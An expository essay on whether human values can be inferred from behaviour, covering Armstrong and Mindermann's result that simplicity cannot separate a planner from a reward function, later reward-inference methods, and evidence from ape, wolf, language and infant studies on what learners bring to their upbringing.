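Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Suppose a woman walks along the main road to a bakery to get cake. One reward function gives her 10 points for eating the cake and none for the walk. Another gives her 10 points for setting out along the main road, none for eating the cake, and minus 10 for leaving the bakery without it. Both give 10 points for the whole trip and zero for coming home with nothing, so she would behave the same way under either. If roadworks closed the main road, she would take a side street under the first function but repeatedly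 set out along the closed road under the second, because setting out earns the points.

Rawat and Rust give a general formula for such substitutes. They also mention a trivial reward function, the logarithm of each action's probability, that fits any noisily rational behaviour perfectly. But if an observer can watch the same person in two sufficiently different environments, only one reward function will fit, apart from an added constant. In the bakery example, the observer could close the road and see what she does.

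### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Someone's decision to close a road is evidence of what she values only if she is choosing well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about a person's values without assuming that she chooses well.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person in three parts. The policy, π, specifies what she does in every possible situation. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all her foresight, mistakes and bad habits, so p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict everything she will do, so incomplete knowledge of her behaviour is not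 the difficulty. The observer must then infer p and R from π.

They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward function and always produce π. The cake eater's choice therefore has at least these three explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | What a helper maximising her reward would serve |
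|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake |
| She hates cake and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Salad |
| She has no preferences and follows a reflex | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Either |

Each explanation predicts the same choice, so watching her for longer doesn't help. A helper still needs to know which is right.

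Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about faulty reward signals to the helper. Regret is the difference between the reward a person gets and the most she could have got. Whatever the helper does, its regret will be at least half the greatest possible regret for some reward function. Suppose the helper serves either cake or another dish, and she values one at 1 and the other at −1. Serving the wrong dish causes the maximum regret of 2. If the helper serves cake with probability q, its expected regret is 2(1 − q) if she likes cake and 2q if she hates it. At least one of these figures is always 1 or more, so a helper that wants to minimise its worst-case expected regret can do no better than toss a coin. Her policy is compatible with every reward function, so knowing it does not reduce this worst-case regret.

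The result is an instance of another of Hume's arguments, that no statement about what is the case settles what ought to be. It follows from the set-up alone. On its own it is not very alarming, because the no-free-lunch theorems also allow absurd possibilities, and a preference for simplicity deals with many of them. The more surprising claim is that this preference doesn't help here.

### Why simplicity does not choose between them

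Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the Kolmogorov complexity of the two together. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But three kinds of pair, which they call degenerate, are hardly more complicated than the policy:

- The rewards are all zero, and the planner produces π regardless.
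- The reward is 1 for whatever π does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward.

Any of these can be programmed by adding only a few lines to the program for π, but none is a useful account of what a person wants. If someone swaps the labels and she picks up the wrong dish, a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does will count the mistake as what she wanted.

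The true account, (p, R), also has a reversed version, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Both pairs produce the same policy because the two minus signs cancel out. Suppose she actually likes cake but cares more about her health, and eats cake because she is short-sighted. The reversed pair describes someone who dislikes cake, dislikes being healthy even more, and has a muddled planner that happens to steer her towards the lesser evil. A helper that accepted the true account would encourage her to eat salad, while one that accepted the reversed account would keep her away from it.

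Reversing a pair takes only a few extra symbols. If these add ten bits, a simplicity prior makes the longer version about a thousand times less probable, but which version is longer depends on the programming language.

These results depend on the language being "reasonable". For Armstrong and Mindermann, this means that the operations that build the alternative pairs, such as finding the largest of several numbers or reversing a sign, add at most a fixed number of bits that seems intuitively small. Given such a language, they can prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. But researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

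They only conjecture that the true pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones. They argue for this informally, because formally defining a true account would practically solve the problem. A true account would need a lot of detail about people's errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and even change their minds about it, so any particular account includes choices that the policy doesn't determine. And thinkers have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

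Other kinds of simplicity don't obviously do better. A prior that favours fast programs still allows the reflex, which runs as quickly as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but still allows a mixture that explains the person's behaviour by reflex in some situations and by a reward for doing whatever she does in others.

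### The comparison with physics

One critic of the paper replied that Occam's razor might be sufficient, because the paper's argument would also make the razor useless in physics. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, much as behaviour can be explained by applying a planner to a reward function. Someone could suppose that the universe began empty, with laws that specify every later event. That description is hardly longer than the shortest possible one, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

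The critic also thought that the arguments for the conjecture did not address the main issue. A true account of someone's values might be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce her policy π. The shortest program for π would then already contain the true planner and reward function, and the degenerate pairs, which have to include π, would be slightly longer. The critic suspected that this was false but thought the paper had not ruled it out. Simplicity seems to guide some everyday judgements about values. If a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives it in public and chooses ineffective charities, the simplest explanation is that he wants people to think he cares.

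Stuart Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict events, and that prediction doesn't require separating values from mistakes. The critic pointed out that physicists also ask what would have happened in other circumstances, usually by changing the initial conditions while keeping the laws. Armstrong then compared the accounts to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two complicated pictures has to be larger than one that unpacks into the first picture alone, unless the second is easy to derive from the first. Here the first picture is the policy and the second is the complete record of a person's biases. This supports the conjecture only if there is no simple way to derive the biases from the policy, and his evidence for that was that nobody had yet done so. Another participant doubted that people have a reward function in their heads that drives their behaviour. If they don't,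 the simplest explanation of the policy is unlikely to contain one.

The critic is right that the conjecture is unproved, but the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because the simplest account would still have a reversed version that is almost as simple. The critic replied that the same trick works on any theory, since a physicist could also insert two changes that cancel out. Physicists can ignore such changes because they don't affect any prediction, but a helper has to choose between the two accounts to decide whether to bring the cake.

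### Normative assumptions

Armstrong (2020) explains in *Learning human preferences* that asking her doesn't avoid this result, because speaking is also behaviour. If she says she wishes she had chosen the salad, the degenerate pairs fit that remark as well as they fit her choice of the cake. A machine could treat everything people say as words chosen for their effect, as it might treat a dishonest politician's speech. To learn from what she says, it needs an assumption about when people mean what they say.

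Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one that specifies how behaviour reflects values and cannot be learned by observing the behaviour. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a machine needs only a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases to work out what the categories mean. It can then learn from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, values and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. For example, the effect of an irrelevant number on what someone will pay is formally very close to a taste, and moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. The machine would then treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human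 behaviour, and would make serious mistakes wherever it had no labels. Greater intelligence would not fix this if the categories are poorly defined. Language models have since been trained on a great deal of this material, so researchers can now partly test which scenario is closer to the truth.

In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose a person eats cake but approves when a helper brings her salad. If the same values lie behind both responses, the difference must come from bias. This would still require assuming that biases vary more than values between acting and approving, but it might reduce the number of labels the machine needs.

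Looking at how a person reaches her decisions might also help show what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and be relying on the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could inspect her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to trust that a variable called "probability of winning" represents what its name suggests, and a human brain has no named variables to inspect.

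### Attempts to supply the missing assumption

One remedy is to study behaviour for which the goals are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it can infer rewards from new behaviour. They prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows. The new behaviour has to come from the same source as the training examples.

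In one test, a simulated robot arm only gestured towards where an object should go, without ever picking anything up. A program trained on the rewards the network inferred from these demonstrations scored 0.82 for closeness to the goal, where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal itself. A program trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less. On a simpler reaching task, the network also did well when the arm consistently aimed at the wrong place, as long as the right place could be worked out from the wrong one. By the same reasoning, the network could learn from examples of people who always choose what they hate, and would then infer that the cake eater wants salad.

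In Schwarzer and colleagues' experiments, a simulator supplied correct rewards for 1,280 tasks, with 10,000 scored states for each. When the demonstrations of the pick-and-place task were misleading, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 scored states each reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.02. The inferred rewards also sometimes had loopholes in situations that the scored states didn't cover. No simulator can supply the correct scores for human values, so someone would have to provide them, and would make the normative assumptions in doing so.

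*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead makes assumptions about how people improve. It considers someone who is still discovering what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, it can do nearly as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is the best, but it can't work out how she values the alternatives. Someone who always picks cake might like it far more than salad, or might like both equally and have no reason to switch.

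The observer can learn more if the person choosing is noisily rational and her estimates of her own tastes approach the truth. If she picks cake 90 per cent of the time and β is 1, cake is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than salad. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the error of an observer that converts choice frequencies into rewards like this. The average error shrinks over time if the learner improves quickly enough and keeps choosing every option often enough. The method can't measure the preferences of someone who never chooses salad. It also assumes that β isn't negative. A negative β would mean that she tends to pick what she likes least, so the method excludes the perverse cake eater. It is still a conjecture that an observer can match a noisily rational learner's choice probabilities with a similar guarantee. The researchers also acknowledge that the model leaves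 out the limits on human reasoning.

Most of what people care about never shows up in their choices. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, doesn't want one either. He argues that people can make such predictions because values have a rational structure, in which people want many things for the sake of others. In a slightly rearranged form, his proposed formula for the value of an outcome o is:

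V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

Here r(o) is the value the person places on o for its own sake, the sum covers the possible consequences x, and the probabilities are her own estimates. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to Miriam, and she thinks a vaccination would reduce her risk from 20 to 8 per cent. The vaccination is then worth 100 × 0.12 = 12 to her. An observer who knows how she feels about flu can predict that she will want the vaccination, and one who sees her get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might instead assign the reward to vaccination itself.

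De Font-Reaulx offers an argument rather than an experiment. The method needs some correct values to start from, and we can't use the formula to check whether those values have the right sign. If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam values for its own sake, all her other values change sign too, and they fit together just as well. He also leaves open what an AI should do when someone wants something because of a false belief, as when a smoker wants to smoke because he thinks it is almost harmless.

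It can also help if a learner knows which actions are alike. If someone scolds a robot for stealing sweets, it ought to become less likely to do other things she considers harmful, which is easier if it groups actions as she does. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with short descriptions of 50 actions. English speakers in the United States rated the actions on ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness, and people also judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers then gave simple learning programs similarity judgements from 20 language models. Each program spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions, with the human ratings as its reward, and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

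The closer a model's similarity judgements were to people's, the better the program did on both sets of actions, and the fewer low-rated actions it took while learning. The exception was difficulty, where human-like judgements made no significant difference on the new actions, perhaps because people differ in what they find difficult. Human-like judgements also didn't help in a control experiment where the reward was the number of characters in the description. In simulations, using sufficiently distorted similarity judgements was worse than using none.

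Wynn and colleagues treated the ratings as the true reward, so they assumed an answer to the problem of inferring values from behaviour. They describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient. Still, their results are evidence that a bias can make values easier to learn without containing those values. The language models had acquired that bias by training on text, and nobody had designed it for this purpose.

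## The same upbringing given to different learners

The learning programs in Wynn and colleagues' experiment all received the same human ratings, but how well they learned from those ratings depended on the similarity judgements they started with. The second premise of the blank-slate objection is that what any learner gets from its upbringing depends on what it starts with. Nobody disputes that a fish raised in a Mormon household would fail to learn the family's values. It is more debatable how much machinery a learner needs to turn out well after a good upbringing, and whether that machinery is harder to build than good character.

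### Fur coats and multiplication

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky claims that niceness that depends on a good childhood is harder to program than unconditional niceness. He bases this on a comparison with fur that grows only in the cold, which requires a cold sensor as well as the fur. He calls it a truism of evolutionary biology that conditional responses need more genetic complexity than unconditional ones. Someone who moves an animal with this trait to a cold place will see fur appear and may conclude that the cold alone caused it. Yudkowsky recalls disputes in which biologists described such responses as a way to speed up or bypass evolution, even though evolution had to produce the responses in the first place.

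The commenter who raised the multiplication objection on Overcoming Bias, the blog that first published the essay, thought the truism fails when general intelligence is involved. Another reader replied that the greater simplicity of a rule without exceptions has nothing to do with intelligence. He said it is a property of algorithms in general, and depends on whether you think of multiplication as an algorithm or as a giant lookup table.

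A table of products for every pair of whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while a program of a few lines can produce them all by long multiplication. To make an exception of one pair, a programmer has to add about 20 bits to identify it among the million.

Fur and multiplication differ in how much the surroundings contribute. Cold weather can trigger fur growth, but it provides no information about how to make fur. An animal that grows fur only in the cold therefore needs all the genes for making fur, plus some for responding to temperature. Language is more like multiplication. An animal born speaking Japanese would need genes for tens of thousands of words, but one that learns whatever language it hears gets the words from the people around it. The genes for learning a language could easily take up less of the genome than the genes for all those words. A conditional response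 can therefore be simpler than the finished result if the surroundings supply most of the detail.

Kindness seems to combine caring how other people's lives go with knowing what counts as kind in a particular place. A mind that starts to care only after a good childhood may need everything that a mind that always cares would need. But what counts as kind varies a great deal between places, and it would be easier for a mind to learn the local rules about gifts or grief than to have every society's rules built in. Yudkowsky accepts that some information has to come from the environment. Even his unconditionally nice machine would have to detect what people want in order to be nice to them, so it would already have many of the sensors that a conditional version needs.

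His inference is therefore reasonable for the caring but not for the details. The multiplication objection also has limits. A learner with a short rule for absorbing the local morality would pick up cruelty from cruel parents just as readily, and a machine with a short rule for predicting that morality might predict people's values without holding them. Short rules can also be hard to find; people did arithmetic for thousands of years before anyone wrote down a good method for long multiplication.

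### Chimpanzees in human homes

The same commenter guessed that a chimpanzee with every normal ability except the ability to learn sign language would be more complex to specify than one that could learn it with a proper education. By then, psychologists had given several chimpanzees something close to a human education.

Kellogg and Kellogg (1933), in *The Ape and the Child*, began with stories of children who grew up in the wild. In 1799 hunters found a boy of 11 or 12 in a French forest, and a young doctor spent a long time trying to educate him, with limited success. The boy may have had a mental disability from birth, or his education may have started too late. Nobody could tell which, because nobody knew what he had been like before. Leaving a normal baby in the forest could settle the question, but the Kelloggs pointed out that this would be "morally outrageous". They decided to do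 the reverse and bring a young animal into a human home.

Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee about seven months old, and raised her for nine months with their son Donald, who was two and a half months older. Time's *Babe & Ape* reported that Gua acted as a child would, within the limits set by her anatomy and her brain. That summary states the second premise, but so vaguely that almost any result would have fitted it.

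The experiment with Viki had a more definite outcome. Keith and Catherine Hayes adopted her in 1947, when she was only a few days old, and began teaching her words at five months. According to The New York Times (2024), the couple later said that after two years of training she could say "papa", "mama", "up" and "cup". A human six-year-old knows thousands of words. *Language Instruction in the Laboratory* reports that after six years in a human family, Viki recognised some 35 to 40 spoken words but did not know how to combine them, and that she could say four by the most optimistic count.

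Viki may have struggled to speak partly because chimpanzees' vocal anatomy makes speech difficult. Researchers therefore switched to signs. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, ran a project in which human carers raised a chimpanzee called Nim from the age of two weeks, signing to him and to one another. His teachers taught him signs partly by moulding his hands into the right shapes.

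Nim learned many signs and often strung them together. Terrace's team analysed more than 19,000 of these combinations and at first thought they had found evidence of grammar, because Nim tended to put certain signs, such as "more", in particular positions. They then studied videotapes of the lessons and found that most of what Nim signed followed a prompt from his teacher, and that he interrupted far more than children do. The team concluded that simpler processes could explain everything that had looked like grammar.

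Each of these studies involved only one animal, and an adopted chimpanzee's upbringing differs from a child's. Taking a baby chimpanzee from its mother is probably traumatic, as critics of the Viki experiment later pointed out. Nim also had dozens of teachers in about four years, while most children learn to talk from a few people who stay with them. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, since children with disrupted early lives usually learn to speak in sentences. But the chimpanzees did learn things from people that no wild chimpanzee knows, which shows how much an upbringing can do even for an unsuitable learner. We can learn less about values from these studies, because the researchers mostly measured language.

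### Wolf and dog puppies

Wolves and dogs are a better comparison because they are closely related, researchers can test dozens of them, and the tests concern how they respond to people. In 2021 Hannah Salomons of Duke University and her colleagues published results from 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies. People had cared for the wolves from when the wolves were 10 or 11 days old, around the clock in about three-quarters of cases and for 12 hours a day in the rest. The dogs stayed with their mothers until about six weeks and with their littermates until about eight, seeing people mainly during short routine care, and then went to live with human families.

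In the main tests, an experimenter hid food in or under one of two bowls and indicated the right one by pointing or placing a marker beside it. The dogs did better than the wolves. Science News' *Dogs tune into people in ways even human-raised wolves don’t* reported that the dogs were also 30 times as likely as the wolves to approach a stranger and five times as likely to approach someone they knew. Salomons and her colleagues concluded that domestication had given dogs an early-developing skill for communicating with people.

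In *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences in point following performance* (2022), Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne reanalysed the data and disagreed. Of the 31 dogs that took the pointing test, 18 had already moved in with families. These older dogs had about 2.9 times the wolves' odds of following the point. Dogs still with their litters had about 1.5 times the wolves' odds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

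This doesn't show that the young dogs were no better than wolves. The margin of error on their figure runs from about 0.8 to 3, so it also includes the older dogs' result. In their reply, Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Hansen Wheat et al*, objected that the reanalysis had compared the youngest dogs with wolves of all ages. They reported the following scores, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

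| Group | Number of animals | Correct after pointing | Correct after the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs still with their litter, average age 7.6 weeks | 13 | 70.5% | 85.9% |
| Wolves up to nine weeks old, average age 8.4 weeks | 5 | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Wolves 12 weeks old | 13 | 57.7% | 56.4% |

The marker result is more convincing than the pointing result, where the young dogs' advantage over the 12-week-old wolves only just reached significance, and only in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in the predicted direction. Individual scores also favour the dogs, with seven of the 13 young dogs getting at least 10 of their 12 choices right, compared with none of 26 wolves. An animal that guessed would do this about one time in 50.

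Hansen Wheat and colleagues also suggested that fear could explain the difference between dogs and wolves. A puppy has to approach an unfamiliar person to take part, and another 12 wolves were too nervous to test. The reanalysis found that willingness to approach a stranger predicted success at following a point about as well as species did, so a special skill at reading gestures might not be needed to explain the results. Salomons and colleagues answered that a nervous animal should avoid both bowls, since they were equally far from the experimenter. Every animal in the gesture tests had also passed a memory test that involved the same approach, and wolves and dogs did equally well on that test. But Salomons and colleagues conceded that they could not separate the effects of boldness and species in their data, because nearly all the bold animals were dogs.

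The second premise hardly depends on who is right about pointing. Both sides accept that wolves remain much warier of strangers than dogs do, even when the wolves have had more human care. Clive Wynne, one of the critics, told Science News that this was by far the clearest result of the original study. The dispute matters more for how elaborate a learner's machinery has to be. If Hansen Wheat and colleagues are right, a fairly simple difference in how an animal feels about people can look like a special gift for understanding them. They also point out that goats, pigs, elephants and bats can follow human gestures if people socialise them early.

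The wolves had more human contact than the dogs, which strengthens the finding. Other differences in their upbringing may weaken it. The wolves lost their mothers earlier, and the dogs came from an organisation that breeds assistance dogs, so they may have been unusually attentive to people. Wolves may also become attached to the people who raise them. Hansen Wheat and other colleagues reported in 2022 that 23-week-old wolves treated their handlers much as dogs did in a standard test of attachment, although *Comment on “Human-directed attachment behaviour in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation”* (2023) disputes this.

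It may be impossible to give two animals exactly the same upbringing, because animals partly create their own surroundings. Salomons told Science News that the wolf puppies ran into a corner and hid when she first entered their pen. A puppy that runs up to visitors will get more human company than one that hides, even if the visitors treat both alike. Researchers have more control over neural networks, since they can give different networks exactly the same feedback.

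### The New Soviet Man

One of Yudkowsky's two examples from human societies is the Soviet attempt to create a "New Soviet Man", a selfless citizen who would put the collective first. He writes that "scowling posters and childhood indoctrination" never produced the perfect workers and officials the Marxists wanted, and concludes that no known upbringing makes human children selfless.

This was not a controlled test, because the Soviet Union had no comparison group of similar children growing up without the propaganda. The children who saw the posters also saw shortages, privilege and informers, and they may have drawn sensible conclusions from what the adults around them did. If so, their upbringing failed because it taught selflessness poorly, and innate human limits had little to do with it. Failure was also almost certain if the standard was "perfect" workers, since no society produces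 them. Soviet schooling might have made people somewhat more or less selfish on average, but Yudkowsky gives no measurements.

The example is also the wrong test of whether different learners respond differently to the same upbringing, because it changes the upbringing and keeps the species the same. At best it would show that no upbringing can turn a human child into certain kinds of adult. That is probably true, but experiments in which chimpanzees and children grow up together are much better evidence that the learner matters.

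### Children who make languages

Yudkowsky's other example is creole languages, which he thinks children create when the adults around them speak only a mixture of "pseudo-languages". In *The language bioprogram hypothesis*, the classic statement of this view, Derek Bickerton argued that children largely invent creoles, and that creoles resemble one another because children everywhere draw on the same biological program for language. His main case was Hawaii, where he thought children had turned a pidgin, a makeshift language with little grammar, into Hawaiian Creole in a single generation.

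Historical records support part of this account. *The Role of Diffusion in the Genesis of Hawaiian Creole* finds that the nineteenth-century pidgin lacked the structure of the later creole. The creole's system for marking tense and related distinctions developed late and mainly among people born in Hawaii, as Bickerton's theory predicts. However, many of the children already spoke a full language, so they did not have to invent grammar from scratch. *Substrate influence in Hawai‘i Creole English* cites evidence that the locally born children of plantation workers were widely bilingual before the creole emerged, and argues that Cantonese and Portuguese probably reinforced and expanded some of the creole's features.

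In 2017 linguists published a statistical comparison of 48 creoles and 111 other languages. A computer could distinguish the creoles quite reliably, as Bickerton would expect, but the linguists attributed the resemblance among creoles to shared ancestry, because most descend from Western European and West African languages. For example, 19 of the 23 creoles that took most of their words from a Romance language such as French put the possessor after the thing possessed, as French does, while only 3 of the 24 based on Germanic languages such as English do. The linguists found no feature that all creoles shared and their ancestors lacked, and they doubted that creoles go through a pidgin stage at all.

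The linguist Sandro Sessarego has criticised this comparison without siding with Bickerton. According to UT Austin's *How Creole Languages Evolve May Depend on How People Began Using Them*, he attributes creoles partly to how people learn a second language. Learners borrow its words, arrange them using the grammar of their own language, and lose some features in the process.

Creoles are therefore weaker evidence than Yudkowsky thought for the claim that children create grammar where none existed. They are still consistent with the second premise, since children who rebuild a language from their parents' languages do something that Nim could not. But the dispute doesn't settle whether children contribute a detailed program for grammar or a more general talent for learning.

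A new sign language in Nicaragua provides much better evidence. Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another until a school in Managua brought about 50 of them together in 1977. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success, but the children began signing to each other, and later arrivals learned from them. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (*Children creating core properties of language*, 2004) studied 30 deaf signers who had all begun learning the language by the age of six. Ten had joined the signing community before 1984, ten between 1984 and 1993, and ten later. Each watched a cartoon and described it to another signer. The researchers compared their signs with the gestures that ten hearing Nicaraguans made while describing the same cartoon in Spanish.

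They looked at events such as rolling down a hill, which combine a manner of moving (rolling) with a direction (down). When hearing people's gestures showed both, they always combined them in a single movement, much like the event itself. Spoken languages usually separate the two, as in the English "rolling down". The earliest group of signers used separate signs in 27 per cent of these descriptions, compared with 78 per cent for the middle group and 73 per cent for the latest. Some signers also developed a pattern like "roll descend roll" to show that the rolling and descending happened together. None of the hearing people used this pattern when they gestured while speaking Spanish.

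The children had some material to start with, since many deaf children develop signs for use at home, and these can have a few of the features of a language. But the earliest signers, who were adolescents by the mid-1980s, never fully adopted the changes that younger children were making. Both groups belonged to the same community and saw the same new signs, so age seems to have affected what they learned.

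Senghas and colleagues conclude that children tend to break complex events into parts and put the parts in a sequence, even when nobody around them does. These habits are far less specific than a built-in grammar, and they do not fully determine the resulting language. Adult users of American Sign Language, for example, often combine several pieces of information in one movement, although children learning it begin by splitting them up.

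## What children bring to learning right and wrong

The third premise of the blank-slate objection is that humans acquire human values with the help of structure that evolution supplied. Almost everyone who studies moral development accepts this in some form, but they disagree about what the structure is. It might be a set of moral ideas or something as simple as a baby's enjoyment of company. The objection is stronger if the structure is a set of moral ideas, because an AI without a human brain would then lack more of what children start with.

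### Three things that could be innate

Innate traits can appear after birth, as beards do, and they depend on the environment, as all traits do. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman criticised biologists who called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate. Earlier work had traced the pecking to movements that chicks make inside the egg, and Lehrman thought the word "innate" discouraged people from finding out how the behaviour develops. It is more useful to call a trait innate if an animal develops it without experiences that carry information about it. By this definition, fur that grows only in the cold is innate and a child's vocabulary is not.

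Experimenters can test animals for innate traits by withholding the relevant experience. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, mention evidence that newly hatched female chicks with no relevant visual experience may avoid an aggressor more than they avoid its victim. Nobody can raise human babies that way, so researchers look for abilities that appear before a baby has had much chance to learn them.

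A child who will grow up to be moral could be born with three different things: moral content, learning biases and rewards. Innate moral content would be a judgement or rule, such as that it is wrong to hurt someone on purpose. An innate learning bias affects what a child notices or which generalisation it prefers. Newborns look longer at a face than at the same features scrambled, and Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2026) report in *Newborn Infants Selectively Attend to Points That Refer to Objects* that newborns are also sensitive to pointing. Attending to people isn't moral in itself, but it helps a baby learn more about them than about the rest of its surroundings. An innate reward makes some experiences pleasant or unpleasant from the start. Being held may be innately pleasant, and the sound of another baby's distress may be innately unpleasant, since newborns get more upset by another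 newborn's cry than by a recording of their own.

Children might be born with moral concepts, moral preferences or a liking for approval, and a theorist can accept any of these without the others. A child with no moral ideas might still enjoy approval, and so pick up whatever code the people around it approve of. A child born with a concept of fairness but no liking for fair outcomes would know something about human values without holding them.

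### The case for a built-in moral sense

In 1992 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, attacked the view that the mind is a general-purpose learning device which culture fills. They argued that such a device could not work out how to behave, because success means different things in different parts of life. The qualities of a good meal have little in common with those of a good ally, and a learner can't discover by trial and error which choices will leave it with more grandchildren. They concluded that natural selection must have produced many specialised mechanisms, each suited to a problem our ancestors repeatedly faced.

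Their best-known example is a mechanism for detecting cheats, and the evidence comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show an 8, a 3, a red face and a brown face. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with an even number on one side is red on the other? The answer is the 8 and the brown card, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. When the cards instead describe four drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, about three-quarters succeed. The two puzzles have the same logical form, but breaking the rule in the second is a kind of cheating.

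Yudkowsky cited this result as an example of how humans aren't blank slates in a conversation with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, published in 2023 as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals*. One reader objected that people may find the violators without using logic, because they know what a drinking age is for. Cosmides and Tooby had tried to rule out familiarity as the explanation by testing rules such as "if a person goes to Boston, then he takes the subway", on which people did badly. But nobody could guess that rule from its subject, whereas anyone who hears "alcohol" and "under 18" can guess the drinking rule. A 2022 OpenAI language model failed the standard version of the puzzle ten times out of ten, but succeeded nine times out of ten when the cards were about keeping your hand off a hot stove. Ten attempts is a small test, and the stove rule doesn't involve cheating.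 Still, the result suggests that a system with no evolved cheat detector can do much better on a rule that makes sense than on an arbitrary one.

Steven Pinker made a broader case in *The Blank Slate* (2002), which reprints the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of features found in every known society. The list includes empathy, a distinction between right and wrong, and prohibitions on murder and rape. This is good evidence that a culture cannot teach just anything. It is weaker evidence that moral content is innate, since the list also includes cooking and containers, which people everywhere could have invented because they are useful. Prohibitions on murder could likewise be universal without being innate, because a society that let its members murder each other would not last long.

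The legal philosopher John Mikhail borrowed an argument from linguistics. Noam Chomsky had argued that children end up with a more elaborate grammar than the sentences they hear could teach them, so part of it must be innate. Mikhail thinks the same is true of morality, because people draw fine distinctions that nobody taught them and that they can't explain. Most of his examples involve a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, reports that about 80 per cent of his students at the University of Michigan would divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. About 75 per cent say one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Mikhail explains the difference by proposing that people unconsciously break an action down into its aim, means and side effects, and apply a rule against harming someone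 as a means.

The rule explains only part of the difference. In a survey that Mikhail, Marc Hauser and others published in 2007, 85 per cent of people would allow the diversion and 12 per cent the push. The survey also included two versions in which the side track loops back towards the five. In one, a man's body stops the trolley, so his death is a means to saving them, and 56 per cent would allow the diversion. In the other, a heavy object stops the trolley, with the man standing in front of it by chance, and 72 per cent would allow the diversion. That gap of 16 percentage points is much smaller than the 73-point gap between diverting and pushing. The survey doesn't show whether people were born with the distinction or learned it.

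### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the experiments that did most to popularise the idea of innate morality. They showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second shape then pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it down from above. When offered the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. The preference disappeared when the shapes pushed an object that didn't appear to be alive. In further tests, seven of the eight babies in each group preferred a helper to a neutral shape, or a neutral shape to a hinderer.

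Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). In the original show the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top, and babies like bouncing. When the researchers moved the bounce to the bottom of the hill, ten-month-olds tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the eyes on Scarf's climber didn't point steadily uphill, as those on her own climber had, so the babies may not have understood that it wanted to go up. Laura Schlingloff and colleagues, with advice from Hamlin on the procedure, then showed animated versions to 32 slightly older babies, and 16 chose the helper (*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, 2020).

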